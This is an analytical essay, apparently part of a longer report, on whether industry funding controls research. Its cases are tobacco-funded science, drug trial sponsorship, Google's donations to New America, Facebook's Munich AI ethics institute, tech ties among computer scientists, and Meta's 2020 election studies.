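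Respectable grantees were poor evidence for or against industry control. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry*, an article from the council's lifetime, listed projects at institutions including Harvard, Yale and Johns Hopkins. A defender could cite such a list as proof of quality, while a critic could cite it as proof of how far the money had spread. Some recipients knew that the funding could raise doubts about their independence. In the mid-1990s the biologist Sydney Brenner, who was setting up an institute with Philip Morris money, told Science for *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* that a change of name was partly meant to remove any suspicion that the company controlled the institute. The new name could not settle whether the company had control, and the institute's agreement with Philip Morris would have been far more useful evidence.

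In 1975, one industry supplied all of the council's money and ran its board of directors. An outsider therefore had good reason to ask for the council's documents, but did not yet have enough evidence to say that lawyers were choosing studies. This one case is also not enough to tell how often bodies with the same visible signs were free of industry control. The European Environment Agency notes that examples of manipulation may come mostly from industry partly because industry documents came to light.

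### Reviews of passive smoking

Comparing many papers avoids some of the problems of relying on famous scandals. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews. Two assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have received industry money or taken part in activities the industry sponsored.

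| Authors | Reviews concluding "not harmful" | Other reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known tobacco ties | 29 (94%) | 2 | 31 |
| No known ties | 10 (13%) | 65 | 75 |

Of the affiliated reviews, 29 concluded "not harmful" and 2 did not, compared with 10 and 65 of the unaffiliated reviews. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were therefore about 94 times as high for affiliated reviews. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds ratio was still 88. The 95% confidence interval is wide (16 to 477) because only two affiliated reviews reached any other conclusion, but even an odds ratio of 16 is a very large effect. Affiliation was the only factor they tested that predicted the conclusion.

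A review's conclusion is still not a safe basis for inferring that its author had an industry tie. Ten of the 39 "not harmful" reviews, about a quarter, had no author with a known tie. Some of those authors may have disagreed with most of their colleagues, and others may have had ties that nobody had found. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, criticised a book on passive smoking for omitting that its author was a consultant to the tobacco industry.

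### Drug and device studies

Medicine has more evidence on the effect of sponsorship, and the measured effect is smaller. The standard estimate comes from a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the review gathered 75 studies comparing industry-sponsored research with other research, covering more than 8,000 trials in all.

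Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. The estimate came from 25 of the 75 studies, and the reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality. *Standardization of laparoscopic intraperitoneal onlay mesh repair for incisional hernia*, a paper on hernia surgery, quotes the figure.

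That difference matters a great deal to a doctor reading a whole literature, but it is weak evidence about any one study. If half of all studies were sponsored, then at the rates just given, 56% of the favourable ones would be sponsored. The effect was larger in the passive smoking reviews, where authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to reach the industry's preferred conclusion. This may be because reviewers have more freedom to choose and interpret evidence than researchers running a trial to a fixed plan. It may also be because many drugs work, so an honest trial will often favour its sponsor's product.

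The pattern also varies within medicine. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* found 11 earlier studies of this association in surgery, and only five showed a significant link.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-funded trials with different degrees of industry involvement. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The shares were 91% for trials with an industry-affiliated author and 79% for those without one. Funding share and personnel overlap were therefore both associated with favourable results, but they may largely identify the same trials, since a company that pays for a whole trial is probably more likely to put its own staff on the paper.

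### How a sound study can favour its sponsor

Most of the evidence suggests that sponsored research is not done worse than other research. The earlier 2012 version of the Cochrane review found no difference between sponsored and other studies in the risk of bias, a standard assessment of flaws such as poor randomisation. A smaller comparison, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, looked at reviews of artificial sweeteners and body weight. Most reviews had serious flaws, whoever paid for them, but three of the four sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, against one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. Four reviews are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how checks on method can miss a difference in results between sponsored and other research.

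A sponsor can influence research in its favor before the work starts by choosing the question. Even a flawless trial of a new drug against a placebo doesn't test whether the drug works better than the treatment patients already get, which is what a doctor most wants to know. The council likewise refused to let researchers use its money to compare brands.

The choice of comparison can matter just as much. The 16 Cities Study measured people's exposure to second-hand smoke at work and at home. According to Richard Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, the tobacco company RJ Reynolds originated the study and kept substantial control over it. The published analysis combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, then compared the result with homes. If half of all workplaces ban smoking and have almost no smoke in the air, the average for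 all workplaces will be about half the level in those that allow it. The industry could cite the low average to argue that bans were unnecessary, even though existing restrictions had helped lower it. Barnes and colleagues calculated that smoke-free policies would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others.

Companies can also bias the evidence by choosing which results to publish. If a company runs 20 well-designed trials of a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the company publishes only that one, a reader can check every step and find nothing wrong, because the problem is the missing trials. Guardino and Daynard found in *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"* that tobacco companies often went further, either doing no safety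 research on their products or keeping their findings from doctors and the public.

A sponsor's last opportunity to influence a study is the write-up. The 2012 Cochrane review suggested that conclusions going beyond the data might explain part of the difference between sponsored and other studies. A reader can detect such conclusions by comparing an article's results with its summary, even without knowing who funded it.

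### Whether money changed anyone's mind

None of these comparisons shows that money changed what a scientist believed. Industrial selection, in which companies fund people who already agree with them, could produce the same pattern. In November 1965 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale physician, wrote to a lawyer for the council to ask for funding to work on data indicating that cancer was clinically no worse in smokers than in non-smokers. He already had the data before he was funded, so the letter is better evidence of selection than of a changed mind. The council was still funding him through special projects in 1988, and he later won a major prize for his work establishing clinical epidemiology.

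The industry's choice of sympathetic researchers cannot explain every case. Ernst Wynder had helped establish the link between smoking and lung cancer before Philip Morris supported his research, so he was hardly an existing ally. He regularly thanked his public and charitable funders in print but not the company. Later in life he recognised that tobacco money could insidiously affect research, but not that it might have affected him. If he could not detect such an influence on his own work, readers of his papers are unlikely to detect it either.

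The best test would assign sponsors to scientists at random and compare what the scientists published. Researchers have done something like this with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but nobody has done it with tobacco money. Comparing the same scientists' work before and after their first grant would be a weaker but still useful test. If their conclusions changed, the cause might be the money or new evidence, or the company might have guessed correctly which scientists were already changing their minds.

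Given this uncertainty, people should be very slow to accuse an individual scientist of selling a conclusion. The accusation implies that the scientist would have written something else without the money, and a correlation across 106 reviews cannot establish that about any one author. Most of the council's roughly 1,190 grantees went through the advisory board, and many studied questions on which the companies had no obvious preferred answer. It would be unfair to assume that all of them sold their conclusions, and the assumption would be wrong for most of them.

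It matters much less for judging the council itself, because a company that selects the scientists can shape what a body publishes either way. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* argues similarly that the council could promise grantees complete freedom because companies had no need to interfere with scientists they had chosen for being friendly. That is too harsh on the ordinary grants, given the board's secret ballots, but it fits the special projects well, where the written procedure shows who had the power to choose.

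Replacing dishonest authors or checking their work more closely would not help much where the sponsor picks the authors and the questions. The 1998 settlement between the companies and US states instead required the companies to dissolve the council and two related organisations, and Kessler later barred them from re-creating these bodies in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. But industry-funded research continued under other names. Tobacco in Australia lists the Institute for Science and Health, which British American Tobacco and Brown & Williamson funded, and a new external research programme at Philip Morris.

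## Technology money in universities and think tanks

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) notes that no lawsuit has forced technology companies to release records of their gifts to researchers, the way courts made tobacco companies hand over their files. Outsiders therefore mostly have to rely on CVs, press releases and donor lists. More is known about two cases. In 2017 emails leaked from New America, a Washington think tank that had dismissed a critic of Google, one of its major donors. In 2019 Facebook paid for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and the press later obtained parts of the confidential contract.

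### Google's critic at New America

Eric Schmidt joined New America's board when it was founded in 1999 and later chaired it. By 2017 he was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Intercept (2017) reported that Google and the Schmidt family's foundation had given New America $21 million over the years. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) puts the total from Google, Schmidt and his family's foundation at nearly $20 million.

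Barry Lynn headed Open Markets, a New America programme that studied monopolies. He had warned about concentrated corporate power for 15 years, and technology companies were among his targets. In June 2016 Open Markets held a conference with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, was due to meet Google's top lobbyist and asked Lynn why Google had not been told about the conference in advance. Lynn replied that the event was public, that his co-sponsor had invited Google employees to join a panel, and that his team did not normally alert companies to its events or articles. Slaughter answered that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and that Lynn was "imperiling funding for others".

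The quarrel died down for a year. Then, in June 2017, the EU fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Open Markets published a 150-word statement praising the decision. The New York Times later reported that Schmidt had complained to Slaughter and that the statement had temporarily disappeared from New America's website. On 29 June Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. A member of the team wrote in The Intercept (2017) that she did so within 72 hours of the statement.

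Slaughter gave Lynn two months to move the programme and its eight full-time employees elsewhere, and wanted both sides to agree on an account in which neither disparaged the other. Lynn instead went to the New York Times, which published the story on 30 August. New America dismissed him the same day.

### Two explanations for the dismissal

Slaughter (2017), in *New America's Response to the New York Times*, called it "absolutely false" that Google had lobbied for the team's removal. She attributed the removal to Lynn's repeated refusal to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality. A Google spokesperson said that Schmidt had never threatened to cut off funding. The spokesperson would not deny that Schmidt was displeased, but added that "displeasure and pressure are two totally different things", according to The Intercept's *Google-Funded Think Tank Fired Google Critics After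 They Dared Criticize Google* (2017).

The only claim of an explicit threat is indirect. Sarah Miller, who worked for Lynn, told Axios that Schmidt had given Slaughter a choice between the team and the money (*Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank*, 2017). Miller was repeating what Slaughter had reportedly told Lynn about a conversation with Schmidt. Lynn's own account to Axios was milder. Lynn said Slaughter had made it very clear that Google and Schmidt were unhappy and that there were "big problems".

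Slaughter's explanation has some support. New America (2017) pointed out that it had kept backing Open Markets for a year after the first angry email. It had also housed the programme for more than a decade and paid for Franklin Foer to write a book on the threat from big technology companies. The board hired a consultant, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America. Most of the employees interviewed were confident of its intellectual independence, and the consultant reported that staff did not see Lynn's departure as the result of funder pressure.

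Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Foer told Cohen that New America had backed away from the book before the scandal and embraced it afterwards. He also said he had heard that the think tank's chief fundraiser was worried about Google's reaction. New America's spokesman replied that people at the meeting in question remembered it differently. One employee told the consultant that New America sometimes fired internal critics, which is a reason to give less weight to what other employees said about their independence.

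The two explanations also overlap more than either side admitted. Slaughter complained that Lynn gave too little notice, and the 2016 emails show that notice mattered so much because other programmes could lose funding over Lynn's work. After the story broke, Slaughter told staff that basic courtesy required giving funders a "heads-up" about something really bad. Because Slaughter, the chief executive, held that view, Google did not need to threaten anyone. A battery company also benefited from it. The company's head had once raised the idea of funding New America while objecting to an investigation by one of the think tank's fellows, and Slaughter passed the objections to the fellow's editor, then apologised.

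Google's influence on New America is therefore well supported, whether or not Schmidt ever mentioned money. Structural control is harder to establish, because Open Markets criticised large companies for years before Slaughter removed it, and no known agreement gave Google a say in New America's work. If Schmidt did give Slaughter an ultimatum, the case for control would be much stronger, since it would mean that Google's chairman could have a research team removed on demand.

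### A small share of income

The usual benchmarks for funding share would probably have missed this case. The $21 million from Google and the foundation averages a little under $1.2 million a year over 18 years, or about 3% of New America's 2016 revenue of $38 million. They may have given much more in some years. But all corporate donors supplied only 12% of revenue in 2016 and 8% in 2017, so Google alone could hardly have given much more than the 10% or 15% that other professions treat as worrying.

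New America could not easily afford to lose even a small donor. It had no endowment, its rent had more than doubled since 2014, and before 2017 it was privately forecasting an $11 million fall in its net assets. It later beat its fundraising target, but Slaughter could not have known that during the argument over Warren's speech. For such an organization, the size of its reserves may be a better guide to a donor's power than the donor's share of its income.

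### Facebook's institute in Munich

In January 2019 Facebook announced $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Quiñonero Candela (2019) described it as an independent research centre and named Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics at TUM, as its head. Facebook also offered to give an industry perspective on research proposals. TUM presented the institute as part of a larger expansion of its humanities and social sciences.

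The contract was confidential, but press reports later disclosed that Facebook could stop paying at any time after the initial payment, and that Lütge had to head the institute unless Facebook approved somebody else.

Lütge defended the arrangement in February 2019, in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*. He said the institute had it in writing that it was "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked. He also said it would hire doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts rather than create permanent professorships, which would reduce the pressure to win a second grant and to avoid antagonising Facebook. The institute was also looking for other backers.

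In July 2019 a Green member of the Bavarian state parliament asked the government for the wording of the contract. The science ministry replied that it did not have the text, but it still ruled out any influence by Facebook (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). It relied on TUM's statement that Facebook attached no conditions, and mentioned a planned international advisory board and the university's codes of conduct. The ministry's assurance was therefore no stronger than the university's own. An earlier answer to the Bayerischer Landtag had used nearly the same words. The federal government told the Deutscher Bundestag more generally that company money did not call the independence of research into question and that universities were free to decide whether to accept it.

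Lütge's claim about freedom and the reported terms can both be true, because an institute may spend this year's money however it likes and still worry about next year's. However, Facebook's right to stop paying undermines the argument about temporary posts. A doctoral student needs funding for several years, so the institute would have had to keep Facebook's goodwill throughout the grant, not just at renewal.

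The clause about the director is more unusual. An institute's director strongly influences which projects it takes on, although the clause gave Facebook no say over individual papers. Facebook could choose someone whose approach it already knew and then stop TUM from appointing someone it liked less. Together the two terms gave Facebook strong leverage. Whether that amounted to structural control depends on the rest of the contract and on how easily TUM could have replaced the money. The dispute did not involve any finding that Facebook disliked, so the institute belongs under "unknown".

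Times Higher Education reported that some critics had a different worry, "ethics washing", in which a company gains a reputation for responsibility by paying for ethics research, whatever the researchers conclude. The company would benefit even if the institute were completely independent. The article also gave the opposing view, that industry may legitimately pay for research on ethics.

### Signs that were visible beforehand

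| Indicator | New America, before August 2017 | Munich institute, at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Funding share | Donors' names were public, but not the exact sum from each | The sum was public, and Facebook was the only announced funder |
| Personnel overlap | Schmidt's roles at both organisations were public | Lütge was a TUM professor; Facebook's veto over a successor was hidden |
| Preferential access | The expectation that staff would warn funders was hidden | Facebook had publicly offered to comment on proposals |
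| Publication control | No formal right is known | TUM said that Facebook had no influence, but the contract was secret |
| Compute dependence | Not relevant to its policy work | No sign of any |

An outsider could have learned from public facts that both bodies took money from a company they might want to criticise. The expectation of a warning, the right to stop paying and the veto over the director were more useful to know, but none was public.

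The Munich institute's funding share also depends on whether the body being measured is the institute or the whole university, TUM. Facebook's grant was most or all of the institute's initial outside funding, but a very small part of TUM's income. The institute is the better choice, because losing the grant would probably have little effect on TUM but could put the institute's staff out of work. For the same reason, New America's overall accounts may be a poor guide to the pressure on any one programme.

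After the scandal, New America began to publish the amount and purpose of each donation and told donors more clearly that it would keep its editorial independence. It decided against a formal policy on whether staff should warn funders about unwelcome work, the question that had divided Slaughter and Lynn.

### How common company ties are

Abdalla and Abdalla tried to measure how many academics had such ties. They used faculty lists to identify 267 computer science professors in tenure-track research posts at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley). They then searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 technology companies. A second count added professors who had worked for one of these companies, even as an intern or consultant, or had received doctoral or postdoctoral funding from one.

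| Professors | Tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share where known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 | Direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| All 267 | Any financial tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| 49 with a paper on AI ethics | Direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| 49 with a paper on AI ethics | Any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The last column gives the percentage if none of the unknown professors had a tie and if all of them did. The ranges are wide because Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine the direct funding of 118 professors, or 44% of the total. The percentages among known cases are also probably too high. A single mention of a Google award is enough for a "yes", while a "no" requires a CV full enough to rule such awards out, so professors without company money are more likely to end up as "unknown". Some professors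 may also have left an award off an otherwise full CV, which would bias the percentages downward.

Scholars who wrote about AI ethics, the academics one would most want to be independent, were no more likely to have received company money directly than their colleagues in AI. Among all professors working on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received it, the same 58% as for those who wrote about ethics. The sample was small and came from four elite departments, with data up to 2020, so it is weak evidence about universities elsewhere or about today.

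Bosten and Kleinberg used a much larger and more recent sample, the language-technology papers published from 2000 to 2024. They wrote software to identify companies among the affiliations printed on each paper, using brand names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH". More than a quarter of the papers, 16,226, had an author with a company affiliation. Only 1,574 of these came entirely from company authors. Most of the remaining 90% or so were collaborations with universities or other research institutions.

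The proportion of papers with a company author stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022. It was higher at the most prestigious conferences. At EMNLP, one of the field's two main conferences, it was 35% over the whole period, compared with 18% at workshops. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that this difference may reflect the quality and scope of the papers, the preferences of the conferences, or both.

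The first study counts grants and even decades-old internships as ties to industry, while the second counts only the affiliations listed on the paper itself. A professor who received a Google grant but listed only a university would therefore count as tied to industry in the first study and as purely academic in the second. The results are not interchangeable, but both show that ties to industry are common in academic computer science.

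### Why a common tie is a weak test

The more common a sign of control is, the less we learn from finding it in any one person or body. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that companies control a fifth of the researchers in a field, and that every controlled researcher has a financial tie to industry, which is the most favourable case for the test. If 84% of all researchers have such a tie, the chance that a researcher with a tie is controlled is 0.20 / 0.84, or 24%. Learning of the tie raises the probability by only four percentage points.

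A researcher with no tie at all would be much more informative, since in this example nobody without a tie is controlled, but such researchers are hard to find. Abdalla and Abdalla could confirm that only 23 of 267 professors had no tie, and even those confirmations rest on the professors' own CVs.

Asking about a direct grant from one company is a better test of control than asking about any tie to any technology company. The most frequent single funder in the study had paid 44 professors, about 30% of those whose funding was known. Finding a direct grant from that company could make control by it up to 3.4 times as likely, whereas finding a tie of any kind to any of the 14 companies could make control at most 1.2 times as likely. This also supports the approach in the LAION case, where influence and early access had to involve the same company. An even narrower test would ask whether the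 company can cancel the grant at will, as at the Munich institute. Nobody has counted how many university grants carry such a clause, so it is uncertain how much better that test would be.

### "Google Academics Inc." and its rival sponsor

In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, a US nonprofit, published *Google Academics Inc.*, a report on Google's support for academic research. Abdalla and Abdalla cite the Campaign for several of their examples, including a letter to Congress in which Schmidt relied on a paper without mentioning that Google had funded it.

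Google replied that the Campaign itself took money from Oracle, a software company that would benefit if Google were harmed. Abdalla and Abdalla found this ironic, because Google was using the same argument that its critics made about research it had funded. Some of the academics in the report objected that it counted remote connections, such as Google's gifts to a centre with which they were affiliated, as if Google had paid for their own papers.

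The academics' objection is the more serious of the two, because counting an affiliate of a centre as a recipient of Google money is an error of method whoever paid for the report. The error also matters to the person accused, who may never have known about the gift. Oracle's money is a good reason to check the Campaign's claims, but it does not make them false, and readers can compare each claim with the paper in question.

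Anyone who thinks that Google's funding proves control over a professor should, on the same evidence, think that Oracle controlled the Campaign. The report's criticism of Google does not help to show whether Oracle did, because it carried no risk for Oracle. An investigation of Oracle's own gifts to academics would have been much better evidence of the Campaign's independence.

### Topics and conclusions

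These counts don't show whether company-linked papers on AI study different subjects or reach different conclusions. There is some evidence on subjects, since company ties are concentrated in studies of social media users who share misinformation. Abdalla and Abdalla also point to the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its funding from industry and has, in their view, been largely quiet about ethical problems involving its funders. They accept that the funding may not be the reason, since a technical institute might have been just as quiet without it.

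Bosten and Kleinberg propose two studies of papers' conclusions that their public dataset would make possible. One would compare how company-linked papers and other papers present their findings. The other would follow authors before and after they joined a company, much like the test suggested for tobacco grantees.

Individual cases provide only limited evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses a 2024 article which argued that far-reaching AI policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the article's seventeen authors had company affiliations that it did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that regulation might affect. A note added later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Casper and colleagues compare such calls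 for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation.

The article clearly failed to disclose the affiliations, and a policymaker who knew about them could reasonably have read it differently. But Casper and colleagues identify no such ties for the other twelve authors, who signed the same argument, so the article is weak evidence that the company ties produced its conclusion.

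### The case for company money

Bosten and Kleinberg note that working with a company can give academics data, computing power and a better chance of affecting what happens outside the university. Some of the best-known work in their own field came wholly or partly from industry, including Google's language model BERT and RoBERTa, a later version developed jointly by a company and a university.

A study of Italian researchers, which Bosten and Kleinberg summarise, found that research output rose with industry funding up to a point, after which the benefit disappeared. The pattern differed between disciplines. The result is a correlation, so it may partly reflect companies' preference for researchers who were already productive, but it fits the idea that industry funding helps only in moderation.

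The best argument for ties with companies is that researchers, including the companies' critics, need access to their data. Abdalla and Abdalla, who want universities to be much more careful about industry money, concede that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies give researchers access to systems they guard as trade secrets.

Ray Boshara, a former vice president of New America, told Cohen that Walmart had offered the think tank $1 million along with access to data it could not otherwise get. New America turned the offer down after discussing the risk to its reputation and independence. That protected it from one donor, but its researchers never saw the data. Abdalla and Abdalla would prefer laws that make companies give unaffiliated academics access to their systems, so that researchers could get the data without taking the money.

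## Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020 a group of academics worked with researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's political attitudes and behaviour during that year's US presidential election. The academics used Meta's data, which no law required the company to share, and took no pay from it. They expected intense scrutiny, so they insisted on unusually strong safeguards. An outside observer followed the work for three years, and his account shows which decisions the academics made and which Meta made.

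### The team and its safeguards

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 others. The founders of Social Science One, which builds partnerships between companies and academics, had recommended the two to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

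None of the academics took pay from Meta for the project. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, explains that Meta covered the costs of the research itself, such as recruiting and paying participants and collecting data. Universities and foundations paid for extras such as research assistants and time off from teaching.

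The researchers also registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before they had the data, which made it hard to drop an unwelcome result or switch to a more flattering analysis afterwards. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and the text. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), Meta could not block any results, but it could object that a paper threatened users' privacy or broke a legal obligation. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication.

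The observer was Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He followed about 350 online meetings, did 41 interviews with members of both teams, and read emails, drafts and the journals' reviews. He described what he saw to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

### Replacing the ranked feed

Facebook and Instagram normally use software to rank the posts in a user's feed. Some critics blame this ranking for political polarization and want platforms to show the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested that change in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a randomly chosen group of consenting users a chronological feed, while a control group kept the ranked one. The sample included more than 20,000 Facebook users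 and a similar number of Instagram users, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. But they did not differ significantly from people with ranked feeds in polarization, political knowledge or voter turnout. Guess and colleagues warned that three months might be too short for attitudes to change. People with chronological feeds also kept seeing posts from friends who still had ranked feeds, so the experiment did not entirely remove the ranking's influence.

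Two other experiments had similar results. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. In the other experiment, also led by Guess, the researchers removed reshared posts. This cut the amount of political news people saw but did not detectably change their polarization.

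The first four papers appeared in Science and Nature in July 2023. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the papers added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Science objected to this interpretation, and Wagner agreed, telling Hendrix that no serious researcher had called social media the sole cause. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested.

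### What Meta kept

In "Independence by Permission", published in Science alongside the papers, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. He considered the research independent, but only because Meta had allowed it to be, and he did not think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement.

Academics who work with a social media company often become its temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data about individual users. The academics in Meta's 2020 election studies refused to do this because they wanted no financial ties to Meta, so they never held the raw data. Instead, they checked Meta's code and watched over a shared screen as Meta's staff ran it. Refusing financial ties therefore made them more dependent on Meta's staff.

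The researchers also relied on Meta's software. Nyhan and colleagues used an internal Facebook classifier to estimate whether each user was liberal or conservative, and Facebook's servers ran the experiment. On 2 and 3 November, the day before the election and election day, a technical problem on those servers briefly let more like-minded content through. Nyhan and colleagues reported the fault, which probably made little difference over three months, but they could hardly have prevented it.

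Meta also limited the questions the academics could study. They could switch off existing features or reorder the feed, but Meta would not let them invent new features that might reduce polarization, as some of them wanted to do. This ruled out some of the most useful experiments for learning how to improve a platform.

It was harder to tell whether Meta's staff withheld information. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. The lead researchers on one paper had asked for data on who follows whom, and had understood Meta's answer to be no. After Science accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, then explained that another team in the project had a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.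 He did see Meta's researchers readily offer advice on methods, however.

Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments on the platforms first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. Early headlines then suggested that Facebook was not to blame for America's political problems. There is an innocent explanation for the order, since experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to interest a leading journal, and the academics agreed to it. But they could have started with a paper broadly describing the information on Facebook, which its lead author needed for a tenure case.

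| Decision | Who had the power |
|---|---|
| Which changes to the platforms to test | The academics proposed them, and Meta could refuse |
| Who handled the raw data | Meta |
| How to analyse the data | The lead academics |
| Which papers to finish first | Both, with Meta guiding the choice |
| What the papers said | The lead academics, within Meta's privacy and legal limits |
| How the ordinary ranked feed worked during the study | Meta |

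### A change to the feed during the experiment

The last of these powers caused the most trouble. After the election on 3 November, Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 of these "break-glass" changes in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They point out that the changes altered the control group's feed partway through the experiment, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

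Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to measure views of news from outlets rated poorly for factual accuracy. These outlets' share of all the news views they counted fell by about 24% between the election and early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the fraction of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of that difference.

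The effect can be estimated roughly by setting the chronological feed's fraction at 100, which puts the ranked feed's at about 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's fraction by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59 / 0.76, or about 78, without them, and the difference between the feeds would have been 22% rather than 41%. However, only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after election day. If the reduction applied only on those days, and people saw similar amounts of content each day, the ranked feed's fraction would have been about 68 without the changes, a difference of 32%.

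These figures are only illustrative. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and if false stories surged after the election, the changes may have cut such content by more than 24%. On these assumptions, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, though by a smaller margin than the paper reported.

The finding about attitudes is harder to assess. The comparison between the two groups remains valid for those three months because users were randomly assigned to their feeds. But if the emergency changes also made the ranked feed less inflammatory, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of Facebook, and finding no difference in polarization is weaker evidence about the ordinary version. Still, the chronological group saw far more untrustworthy content without any detectable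 change in their views, which makes it less likely that such content has a large short-term effect on polarization.

### The replies

In their reply in Science, Guess and colleagues acknowledged that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, the ADM+S Centre reports. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they also said that they had made their comparison with the feed Facebook used at the time, and that their overall conclusions still stood. They had warned more generally in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

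Meta told the editor of Science, Holden Thorp, that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner confirmed that Facebook had announced changes publicly, but told Thorp that the researchers had not discussed them widely. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Thorp wrote an editorial to give the caveat more prominence than a letter below the paper would.

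There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to improve the study's results, and the disputed election gave it an obvious reason to make them. Bagchi and colleagues say only that a company that knew researchers were studying it could conceivably make changes for that purpose. The academics are partly responsible, because they could have asked about measures that Meta had announced. But they could not have worked out the full effect themselves, because the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

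Preregistration did not help because it committed the researchers to a plan but left Meta free to change the product they were studying. The critics did their study without Meta's involvement, but they still needed a Meta dataset to detect the change. Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022, so outsiders could not use it to check a more recent experiment.

### Whether the studies favoured Meta

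Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) object to the project's statistics. In another of its experiments, people stopped using the platforms for six weeks before the election, and leaving was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. But Meta's own researchers had used a threshold of 0.1 in a study of the platform's benefits for well-being, and the corrected result would have met that threshold.

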